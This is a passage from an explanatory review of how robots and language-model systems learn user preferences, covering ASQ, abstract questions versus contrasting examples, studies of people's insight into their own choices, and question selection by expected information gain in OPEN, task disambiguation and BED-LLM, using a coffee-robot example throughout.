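Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 metres in five demonstrations. The average is 0.5 metres and the variance is 0.26 ÷ 4 = 0.065 square metres.

Whether 0.065 is high depends on the feature and the scene. Merker and colleagues simulate teachers who attend to every possible combination of features, repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each, and record the variances. This shows which variances are typical for each feature when the teacher attends to it and when the teacher doesn't. If 0.065 is eight times as likely from a teacher who ignored the laptop as from one who attended to it, and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the teacher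 ignored it is 8/9, or about 0.89. These numbers are illustrative. ASQ does this for all the features together and chooses the most probable set of neglected ones. Four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256, so a short list also saves computation.

Features that the user doesn't care about will also vary widely. To avoid asking about such features, ASQ first has a language model, GPT-5.2, judge each feature separately. The model keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would often lead to a clearly bad result, and drops it in unclear cases. This reduces pointless questions but can miss unusual preferences. For example, ASQ may never ask about the bowl, even if the user particularly minds coffee dripping into it.

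The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the weights, it relies on the original demonstrations for the features that the teacher seemed to attend to, and on the new ones for the features it asked about.

Merker and colleagues tested this on simulated teachers, who gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four relevant features, and then gave up to five targeted demonstrations. With one neglected feature, ASQ learned better rewards than two methods that asked about random features, and came close to a version that was told which feature the teacher had neglected. With two neglected features, it still had an advantage, but the size depended on the pair. When they added four irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 removed them from the list, and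 ASQ still did at least as well as random questions in every case. However, the simulated teachers followed the same model of attention that ASQ assumes. None of them cared about the bowl or the fork either, so the test could not show what happens when the filter removes something that matters to the user.

### The test with people

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person gave new demonstrations after receiving no guidance, after seeing the route the robot would currently take, and after receiving a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale as before.

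| What the robot gave the person | Change in reward | Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Its current route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| The name of the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to a small but statistically significant gain in reward. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. People who watched the robot's route often misjudged which feature was the problem.

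Most of the gain depended on how the robot learned from the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it could assume that the person had concentrated on it, and it weighted those demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. This doesn't undermine the benefit of naming a feature, because a robot that hasn't named one has no good reason to use the weighting. But the study gives only weak evidence that people teach better when they know what the robot is unsure about.

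The study also did not test two of the method's main claims. The researchers chose which feature the robot named, and always chose the right one, so the experiment does not show whether ASQ can detect neglect in human demonstrations. Participants knew all four goals in advance, including keeping the mug away from people and electronics, so none of them could be indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore cannot show whether the robot's request separates indifference from neglect.

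### When the variance misleads

ASQ can flag a feature that the user has taught well. In the study, the prompt about the laptop led some people to demonstrate a safe working distance and others to stay as far away as possible. Participants' average distances varied more after the prompt (a standard deviation of 0.137) than without guidance (0.062), even though people were now concentrating on the laptop. ASQ normally examines one person's demonstrations, but a single teacher who keeps a comfortable distance on some runs and a very large one on others could produce the same pattern. The robot would then ask for unnecessary demonstrations and give less weight to the good ones it already had.

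It can also fail to notice that the teacher neglected a feature. If the laptop sits in the far corner during every lesson, the cup passes it at about the same distance each time. The low variance looks like careful teaching, unless the simulated teachers worked in the same scenes, in which case ASQ can't use it as evidence for or against neglect. Either way, the robot learns that the laptop hardly matters. ASQ also assumes that the features vary independently, given what the teacher attended to. But on a small table, a detour around the person can also change the distance from the laptop.

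Sometimes the flag is correct but asking about it helps little. When the simulated teachers neglected height, attending to the other three features happened to produce low routes anyway. The reward was already good before the robot asked for more demonstrations, so they could add little.

Nobody seems to have compared these sources on the same task, although ALGAE, Masked IRL and ASQ all use a scene with a cup, a laptop and a person. The sources also depend on one another. ASQ needs to be given the list, and ALGAE and Masked IRL rely on GPT-4o's general knowledge to interpret a contrast or an instruction. OPEN, a system that calculates which question to ask, also has a language model write its features. The two most direct tests of a model's unaided guesses used the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models may well draw up better lists.

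Merker and colleagues propose that the robot name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations. A user who does not care about the laptop could then answer in a word instead of guiding the arm around the table again.

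## Asking about features in the abstract or showing contrasting examples

Once the coffee robot has its list of features, it has two ways to find out whether distance from the laptop matters. It can ask an *abstract question* about the feature rather than any particular route, such as "Does distance from the laptop matter?" Or it can show *contrasting examples*, two or more concrete options that differ in chosen features, and let the user pick one. The robot uses either answer to update the same beliefs, but what it learns from a pair of routes depends heavily on how they differ.

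### What each answer tells the robot

The robot again starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the laptop hypothesis, 0.3 for the person and 0.2 for height. If the user answers correctly nine times in ten, a "yes" to the abstract question raises the probability of the laptop hypothesis to 0.90.

Now the robot shows two routes that both keep the cup 0.5 metres from the person and 0.1 metres above the table. One passes 0.2 metres from the laptop and the other 0.7 metres, so the laptop is the only reason to prefer either route. A user who doesn't care about the laptop still has to choose, and will pick the farther route half the time. With β at 10, a user who does care picks it with probability 0.99. So when the user picks the farther route, the probability that the user cares about the laptop rises only to 0.67.

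The robot can fix this by accepting "either is fine" as an answer. Suppose that people who don't care say so nine times in ten, that people who do care pick the farther route nine times in ten, and that everyone's errors split evenly between the other two answers. Picking the farther route then raises the laptop hypothesis to 0.95. (That this is higher than 0.90 comes only from the assumed error rates.)

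If the farther route is 0.5 metres farther from both the laptop and the person, the reason for the choice is unclear because both rewards predict the choice equally well, as with Monday's demonstration.

One pair of examples can still test two features if each feature favours a different example. Two of Tuesday's routes, both at the same height, form such a pair. The route round the far edge passes 0.1 metres from the laptop and 0.9 metres from the person, while the other passes 0.8 metres from the laptop and 0.2 metres from the person. A user who picks the second route has all but ruled out the hypothesis that the route should keep away from the person.

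| What the robot asks or shows | The user's answer | Laptop | Person | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Does distance from the laptop matter?" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Two routes that differ only in distance from the laptop | The farther one | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| The same routes, with "either is fine" allowed | The farther one | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
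| Two routes, one of them farther from both laptop and person | The farther one | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Tuesday's routes, close by the person or round the far edge | Close by the person | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These figures rest on the assumption that only one feature matters. If the user cares about both the laptop and their own body, choosing the route near their body shows that the laptop has the larger weight, because that route is 0.7 metres farther from the laptop and 0.7 metres closer to them. The choice doesn't show whether their body matters at all. Two abstract questions would have shown that both matter, but not which matters more.

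### One answer for many situations

If a person says "yes" when the robot asks whether the laptop matters, that answer applies to any table, including ones the robot has never seen. If the person instead chooses between two routes, the robot has to infer what that choice implies for other routes, because the answer directly covers only those two.

In interviews that Li and colleagues ran with GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked one participant whether they enjoyed articles about health and wellness, and they answered "not really". It showed another participant an invented article on yoga and mental health, described as including research, personal stories and tips, and they answered "No". A recommender could use the first answer to skip a whole topic, but it would need more examples to interpret the second, which might be about yoga, mental health or personal stories.

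Abstract answers can also be too vague to use. The participant who didn't much like wellness articles also said they try to avoid politics but sometimes like political articles. That is probably accurate, but it is almost no help in predicting whether they would like a given article. Li and colleagues similarly mention a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The reader may follow professional tennis or want to improve their own serve, and asking them to choose between two headlines would show which.

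Many questions fall between the two forms. In the interviews about stealing bread, GPT-4 asked whether it is ethical to steal a loaf to feed a starving child. This is a type of case, less general than a rule and less specific than a story. The participant said yes, because it helps a child in need. They said it was not ethical if the thief could afford the bread but the shop was closed, because that would damage the shop. The participant volunteered these reasons, as they had the remark about getting back at the corporation.

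### Rules that people break

Participants who wrote their own prompts for the email task had to state rules before they saw any test addresses. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in .edu, having presumably listed only the endings that came to mind. A program that followed the rule literally would have rejected every .edu address. A single .edu example would have shown that the rule was incomplete.

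This case comes from one participant, and Li and colleagues offer it as a possible reason why written prompts did so badly on email. They add that people may lack a clear and complete view of their own preferences, especially in technical areas. The case fits the email results, where only invented examples significantly helped. Participants found both judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a prompt, so ease isn't a reason to choose one form over the other.

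In the .edu case, the participant may not have known what they valued, or they may have known but failed to think of universities. The difference matters for the coffee robot because if people don't know which features drive their choices, their answers to abstract questions are unreliable even about the table in front of them. If they only fail to foresee cases, their answers are sound but incomplete, and a few examples can fill the gaps.

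### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do, most famously in a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view: people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices, and mostly infer their explanations afterwards. If so, a user who tells the robot that the laptop matters might be reporting a general belief that sensible people protect electronics.

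One way to test this is to infer a person's weights from a series of their choices and compare them with the weights the person states. Fitting a regression to people's judgements was already an established approach when *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) compared it with the Bayesian one. But Morris and colleagues argue that the tests from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged the extent of people's self-knowledge. Those studies assumed that everybody chooses by weighing all the attributes and adding them up. Many people take short cuts instead, and someone who describes their short cut correctly will look mistaken when the researcher fits a model that assumes they weigh every attribute. The studies also relied mostly on small groups of undergraduates and gave them no stake in the choices.

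Morris and colleagues ran the test again with 723 people from samples that matched the US population on age, race and gender. Each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, then rated how much weight they had put on each attribute. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The researchers fitted several choice models to each person's choices, including models of common shortcuts, and compared the fitted weights with the stated ones.

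| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their method of choosing correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

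A correlation of 1 would mean that stated weights rise and fall exactly in line with fitted ones. The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and could score close to 1 just by naming it, but its correlations are still high. Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to guess the average correlation. The average guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave.

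People might still have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as an outsider could. To check this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid more for reporting that person's weights more accurately. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to have had some information about their own reasons that their choices didn't reveal.

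This is encouraging for the abstract question but doesn't test it directly. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, had just made 100 choices of the same kind, and were given the list of attributes. A user who is simply asked "Does distance from the laptop matter?" has had no such preparation. The lower figure for films also suggests that accuracy depends on the subject, though the study doesn't show why films were harder.

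Individuals' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including questionnaires about how much insight people think they have, and none worked. A robot therefore can't find out whose answers to trust by asking users how well they know themselves.

Only 40% of participants chose by a weighted sum, as the coffee robot's model assumes. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. A robot that infers weights from their choices between routes is fitting the wrong kind of model, as the older studies did, so contrasting examples also have a weakness.

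Together with the email case, these results support the second interpretation of the .edu mistake. People can often say how much a feature matters when someone points it out, but they have more trouble writing, unaided, a rule that covers cases they haven't seen. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also fits this interpretation, since people who were given a list of the likely features wrote instructions nearly as useful as their choices.

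### Asking why after a choice

If a choice between two routes has more than one possible cause, the robot can simply ask for the cause. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added such a question to each comparison. After picking one of two drives by a simulated car, the user also said which feature was most responsible for the preference. The method models that answer much as it models the choice:

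probability of naming a feature ∝ exp(β × feature's weight × difference between the two options in that feature)

In the coffee example, take the pair in which one route is farther from both the laptop and the person. The choice alone left the laptop at 0.56 and the person at 0.33. If the user then names the laptop, with β again at 10, the laptop hypothesis rises to 0.93 and the person hypothesis falls below 0.01. (For a feature with a negative weight, such as height, the size of the weight has to go into the formula without its sign, or the robot would expect people not to name the things they most dislike.)

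Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. The learner had seven driving features, including speed, distance to other cars and staying in the right-hand lane, and it built a driving style from each set of answers. The students then compared the two styles in ten new traffic scenes and chose the one learned with the extra question 74% of the time. This is a good result, but the study was very small, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the method with the extra question got two answers per comparison instead of one.

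In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues unexpectedly found that people also made more reliable comparisons when they were asked the feature question as well, with an average β of 5.65 against 1.6. For two drives one unit of reward apart, this means picking the better one 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. One explanation is that the method chose pairs that differed in very few features, to make the feature answer useful, and such pairs are easier to judge. If so, using pairs that differ in one feature makes the comparison easier as well as making the reason for the choice clear. Users also thought that considering the features had helped them compare.

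Simulations suggested that the system should let people skip the feature question when they don't know the answer. A forced guess misled the learner more than a missing answer did.

### Treating what the user leaves out as unimportant

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, learn more from each reason a user gives by also using the features the user did not mention. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, this suggests that weight doesn't matter to them. The method then swaps the weights of the two mushrooms and adds the altered pair to the training data with the same preference. When a user names one of six features, the method can swap any combination of the other five, so a single answer yields 31 extra comparisons.

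This works well when the hint is right. In simulations where only one of the six features mattered, the method needed far fewer comparisons to learn the reward than learning from plain choices did, though the advantage shrank as more features mattered. It also beat plain choices on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

The coffee table example shows how the inference can go wrong. Suppose the user prefers a route 0.8 metres from the laptop and 0.9 from the person to one 0.1 from the laptop and 0.2 from the person, and names the laptop as the reason. Swapping the distances from the person gives Tuesday's two routes, one at 0.8 and 0.2 and the other at 0.1 and 0.9. The method would record that the user prefers the first, which passes close to the person. Someone who cares about both distances but mentioned only the more important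 one might well disagree, and the robot would have assumed the answer to the question it most needed to ask. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming only that a feature doesn't matter for the values in that particular pair, not that it never matters.

They also compared how much effort each form of question took. Thirty-six participants, 12 for each form, judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. One group only chose the better mushroom, another also compared the two on every feature, and the third also described the important features in words. Comparing every feature made it harder for people to describe their preferences and took significantly longer than only choosing. The group that gave descriptions showed neither effect.

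That last finding is odd, because by the study's own account this group answered everything the feature-by-feature group did and also wrote descriptions. With a dozen people in each group, differences between the people could explain it. The participants were also calculating each mushroom's score from a reward function the researchers had taught them to read, not expressing their own tastes. So the study shows that people can report features they have just read about, but it gives little evidence of how hard it is for people to identify the features behind their own preferences.

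### Reasons in plain words

Both of these methods need a fixed list of named features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes *ReCouPLe*, which takes reasons as ordinary sentences such as "because the cube is larger".

A neural network turns each robot movement into a long list of numbers, and a language model turns the reason into a list of the same length. These lists work like directions in space. ReCouPLe splits the movement into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it, and the reward splits in the same way:

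reward = reward along the reason + remaining reward

Training then requires the part along the reason to account for the user's choice. In the stricter version, it also penalises any difference between the two options in the remaining reward:

penalty = (remaining reward of A − remaining reward of B)²

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour for a given task, so size and colour predicted the choices equally well. The test swapped the colours. On the picking task, a reward learned from choices alone ranked the right movement higher 98% of the time before the swap and 54%, about chance, after it. ReCouPLe, which learned from a second task at the same time, reached 82% after the swap. Learning from the second task without reasons gave 60%, and adding the reasons as an extra training signal,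 without the split, gave 62%. With camera images as input, ReCouPLe got 71% right and the choices-only reward got 17%, which means the choices-only reward was mostly following colour.

The choices-only learner still learned to go by colour, even though its instruction for each task already mentioned the relevant feature, "the larger cube".

Users may not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. With 16 different wordings of the reason, accuracy rose to 87%. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and on the cube tasks the reason was always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or costly to collect, and they have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. The original experiment also used 1,000 comparisons per task, far more than a user would make in practice.

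### Examples that pull features apart

A system can sometimes separate two features without the user naming either. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, worked with photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training photographs, 95% of the birds were on the matching background, so a program could do well by looking only at the background. The researchers let the program choose which photographs a person should label next, and it always chose those where it was least confident:

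uncertainty = 1 − probability of the most likely label

The photographs the program was unsure about were the useful ones, such as a water bird on land, where bird and background suggest different labels. Labeling one such photograph shows whether the bird or the background determines the label. The program needed one-fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random selection. The difference was smaller on other image and text datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

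This worked only for networks pretrained on a large, general collection of images. Networks trained from scratch gained nothing or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained networks represented bird and background in a way that made them much easier to tell apart, which may be why these networks could detect the conflict. These classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains are out of date, but the same principle is behind Tuesday's pair of routes.

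The method also needs conflicting cases. One photograph in twenty had a mismatched background, but Monday's table gives the robot no comparable case. A language model that writes its own examples, as in GATE, could describe the table with the laptop moved, but it won't necessarily do so.

### When each form is the better choice

Abstract questions work well for features that have an everyday name and that the user has dealt with before. One answer applies to many tables, and a "no" can rule out a fork or a bowl without showing the user any drawings. Asking directly is also the obvious way to find out whether a feature matters at all, because a user who cares about it a little and one who picks at random can make the same choice between two routes.

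Contrasting examples work better than abstract questions for finding out how close is too close, which of two features matters more, and whether a stated rule still applies in an unusual case. The two routes should differ in one feature, or each be better on a different feature, and the user should be free to have no preference. Such a pair may be impossible on a small table, where one detour can change both distances. The robot should then show the pair it has and ask which feature decided the user's choice.

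The two forms can also be used in sequence. The robot can ask whether the laptop matters and, if the answer is yes, show one route that passes 0.3 metres from it and a slower one that passes 0.6 metres away. With the email participant, the system could have accepted the rule about .com and .co.uk, then shown an address ending in .edu. GATE used only one kind of question per interview, so we can't tell from its results how much such a follow-up would help.

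## Choosing the question that will tell the most

The coffee robot can ask about any feature on its list or show the user any of a huge number of pairs of routes, but the user will only put up with a few questions. The robot should therefore start with the question that is likely to reduce its uncertainty most. To find it, the robot needs to measure how uncertain it is now and predict how uncertain it would be after the answer to each question.

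### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which depends only on the probabilities of the hypotheses:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The coffee robot starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the laptop, 0.3 for the person and 0.2 for height, so its entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. Its entropy would be 0 if it were sure of one hypothesis, and 1.585 bits, the highest possible for three hypotheses, if all three were equally likely.

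*Expected information gain* is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Suppose for now that the user always answers correctly, and that the robot asks "Does distance from the laptop matter?" Half the time the answer is "yes" and the entropy drops to 0. Otherwise it is "no", which leaves probabilities of 0.6 for the person and 0.4 for height, an entropy of 0.971 bits. The average is 0.485 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.485 − 0.485 = 1.00 bits.

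| "Does … matter?" | Chance of "yes" | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Expected gain | Expected gain if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the person | 0.3 | 0 | 0.863 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Height above the table | 0.2 | 0 | 0.954 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A yes-or-no question can give at most one bit of information, so the robot can't do better than the laptop question. If it starts there, it will need 1.5 questions on average to find the right hypothesis, compared with 1.7 if it starts with the person and 1.8 if it starts with height.

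Wrong answers are expensive. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, the laptop question loses almost half its value.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the truth were known

For the laptop question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. One answer in ten is wrong, so even if the robot knew the user's wishes, 0.469 bits of uncertainty would remain. The difference is 0.53 bits, as in the table. This form also shows when a question is useless. Suppose half of all users like strong coffee, whichever feature they care about. The answer to "Do you like your coffee strong?" has an entropy of 1 bit, and it would still have 1 bit if the robot knew the right hypothesis, so the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

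The same calculation works for pairs of routes. With β at 10, asking the user to choose between Tuesday's two routes (close by the person or round the far edge) gives 0.76 bits of information. A pair that differs only in distance from the laptop gives 0.29 bits, or 0.67 if the user may say "either is fine". A pair in which one route is farther from both the laptop and the person gives 0.24 bits.

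Tuesday's pair seems better than the laptop question at 0.53 bits, but the comparison depends on the assumed error rates. A β of 10 means that people almost never misjudge routes as different as these. With β at 2, the same pair gives only 0.22 bits. A robot that overestimates how reliably people compare routes will show them too many routes and ask too few plain questions.

### A language model for the words, a calculation for the choice

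This arithmetic needs a list of features and a probability for every possible set of weights, and GATE has neither. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in a system called OPEN. A language model handles the parts that require general knowledge or wording, and a conventional statistical program tracks the weights and chooses the questions. They tested OPEN on recommending news articles, with GPT-4 as the language model.

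1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The program gives each weight a bell curve centred on zero, and makes the curve wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The program looks for the most informative comparison. Each option contains exactly two of the ten features, which allows 45 options and 990 pairs of options, and the program picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
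4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question and invents an example article for each option.
5. The program updates the weights from the user's choice.
6. To predict which of two real articles the user would prefer, GPT-4 scores both articles on the ten features, and the program applies the weights.

An exact update would take too much computation, so the program keeps a sample of imaginary users, each with a full set of ten weights. Suppose the question offers an article on science and politics or one on sport and food. One imaginary user has weights of 1.5 for science, −0.5 for politics, 0.2 for sport and 0.3 for food. The options score 1.0 and 0.5, and the choice model gives this user a 62% chance of picking science and politics. Another, identical except for a weight of −0.5 for science, would pick it 18% of the time. If the real user picks science and politics, the program gives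 the science lover about 3.4 times as much influence as the other. It then fits a new bell curve to the reweighted sample and draws fresh imaginary users from it. (The weights in this example are illustrative.)

GPT-4's ranking strongly affects the questions. Features that GPT-4 considers important get wider bell curves, which mean more uncertainty and therefore more to learn, so the program asks about them first. The curve for the lowest-ranked feature is so narrow that its weight starts out almost fixed at zero. If that feature is a reader's main interest, OPEN will take a long time to discover it.

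### What the OPEN study found

Handa and colleagues recruited between 39 and 48 people through Prolific for each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times, seeing the headline and opening of each. The researchers calculated the score like GATE's main one, but used the accuracy of the predictions instead of p(correct).

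The conditions varied which system wrote the questions and which made the predictions. OPEN did better at both, according to a bar chart without printed values. When OPEN made the predictions, its own comparisons led to better results than those GPT-4 wrote when prompted for an informative question. When both systems made predictions from the same transcript of OPEN's comparisons, OPEN's were better. So GPT-4 seems to have been worse than a simple weighted sum at working out a person's tastes from a series of choices.

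When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed comparisons, including the ones OPEN had chosen, which fits GATE's result on articles. But OPEN's comparisons did better still when OPEN also made the predictions. The study can't show which kind of question reveals more, because OPEN's program can only learn from a choice between A and B. A participant who wrote a paragraph about their hobbies may have revealed more than one who answered ten comparisons, but only GPT-4 could interpret the paragraph. A stronger model might get more out of it, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one. Handa and colleagues suggest finding a way to include open-ended answers in OPEN's calculation.

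The wording step mattered. When participants saw the raw lists of features for the two options instead of a question, the predictions became worse. One participant was "thoroughly confused".

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, and converted the rankings into weights with a fixed formula. These weights predicted people's choices worse than the weights OPEN had learned, and they conclude that people's rankings are a poor guide to their preferences. This seems to conflict with Morris and colleagues' finding that people know their own weights rather well. However, a ranking doesn't show whether someone's favourite topic matters slightly more than the next one or ten times as much. OPEN's weights also predicted choices worse after the researchers reduced them to a ranking, so at least part of the lost accuracy came from using rankings.

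Participants found OPEN no more mentally demanding than the other methods. The study covered only one topic, and the features stayed fixed throughout the conversation.

### Keeping candidate solutions instead of weights

Weights suit a robot that chooses among routes, but many requests have no obvious list of features. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give the example of a request for a program that searches for an item in a list. A language model can easily write several programs that fit it:

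- one that returns true or false
- one that returns the item's position, or nothing if the item is missing
- one that returns the position, but stops with an error if the item is missing
- one that returns every position at which the item occurs

Their method uses a set of candidate solutions, written by the model, in place of a belief about weights. The model also writes a few candidate questions, and the method works out which answer each solution implies for each question. It then asks the user the question that best divides the solutions, adds the answer to the request as a new requirement, and starts again.

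If all candidates are equally likely and each one implies a definite answer, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. Twenty candidates have an entropy of 4.32 bits. A question that splits them ten and ten leaves 3.32 bits whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit. A question that splits them eighteen and two gains only 0.47 bits on average, because the user will probably give the answer that removes just two.

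A question with more possible answers can give more information. For the four search programs, "Should it return a single position?" gives one bit. Asking what the program should return for an item that isn't in the list gives two bits, because each of the four programs does something different. The system could even show the user every candidate and ask which one is right, but the user would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues think a good compromise is a question with a few possible answers that split the candidates evenly.

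The method treats all candidates as equally likely because the model's own probabilities may be unreliable. A test on a version of the game 20 Questions supports this choice. A model asked ten yes-or-no questions to guess an animal, then was scored from 0 to 10 by how high the right animal ranked in its final list. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 when the method assumed equal probabilities, 4.1 when it used the model's own, and 4.9 when the model was just prompted to ask an informative question. The test used only 15 animals.

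OPEN, by contrast, builds its starting belief on GPT-4's ranking. In the coffee example, equal probabilities would make all three yes-or-no questions worth 0.92 bits, so the robot would have no reason to ask about the laptop first. Ignoring the laptop's probability of 0.5 wastes questions if that number reflects what most people care about, but if it reflects a quirk of the language model, relying on it will delay the right question for users with unusual wishes. Neither study tested both approaches on the same people.

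A second experiment used programming problems. Each question was a test case. The system either asked whether a given input should produce a given output, or gave only the input and asked for the output. The figures are the percentage of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

| Problems and model | Confirm an output: first question the model proposed | Confirm an output: most informative of five | Supply an output: first question the model proposed | Supply an output: most informative of five |
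|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Simple problems, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Competition problems, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| Competition problems, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that calculating the gain helps stronger models less. This was true on the simple problems, which GPT-4o-mini already solved about 70% of the time without asking anything. On the competition problems, the stronger model improved more, by about 12 points compared with 8 or 9. The benefit may depend more on how much room a model has to improve than on how strong it is.

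A correct reference program answered all the questions, so the answers contained no mistakes. Users would make some mistakes, and would have to work out the right output for an odd input by hand.

### Unpredictable answers that carry no information

Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that anyone who knew the right solution would also know the answer to the question. Under that assumption the second term of the formula is always zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. But such a question may not help to find the solution, as the question about strong coffee shows. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film recommendation system that asks which ice cream the user prefers. People's answers vary a lot, but they don't help to choose a film.

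Their method, BED-LLM, keeps both terms, scoring a question by the entropy of its answer minus the entropy that would remain if the correct hypothesis were known. It calculates both from the probabilities the language model gives to each possible answer under each candidate hypothesis. They illustrate this with two questions from a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person were known, so it scores 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, of which 0.88 would remain, so it scores 0.01. A method that used only answer entropy would rate the two questions almost equally.

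When their prompt contains a long history of questions and answers, language models often suggest hypotheses that contradict the earlier answers. BED-LLM therefore checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer, discards any hypothesis that doesn't fit, and treats the rest as equally likely.

The main test was the full game of 20 Questions, with a hundred targets in each of three categories and a second language model giving the answers. These are the percentages of targets that GPT-4o identified:

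| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for an informative question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The same, but reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Pick the best from BED-LLM's own candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Choose the most even split | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

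Averaged across six models, BED-LLM identified the target 37.4 percentage points more often than prompting did. The fifth row shows how much the calculation depends on the beliefs it uses. Without the check, a question chosen by expected information gain was often worse than one GPT-4o wrote directly.

Guessing an animal is easier than learning someone's tastes, because almost every question about an animal has a definite answer. Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film preferences. After each of five multiple-choice questions, the system recommended ten films. These films scored higher than those from simple prompting, though prompting came closer here than in the game. Choosing questions only because their answers were hard to predict gave no improvement over prompting. The 200 users were language models playing characters, and the same models rated the recommendations, so this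 is weaker evidence than OPEN's study with people.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still don't always choose the best questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with missing facts, where the researchers could work out exactly which facts were needed. The models often failed to name the smallest set of facts that would be enough to solve the problem, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. However, models that started with the wrong question but kept asking about relevant facts ended up with enough information nearly as often as those that started with the right one.

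### When the robot is sure of the wrong thing

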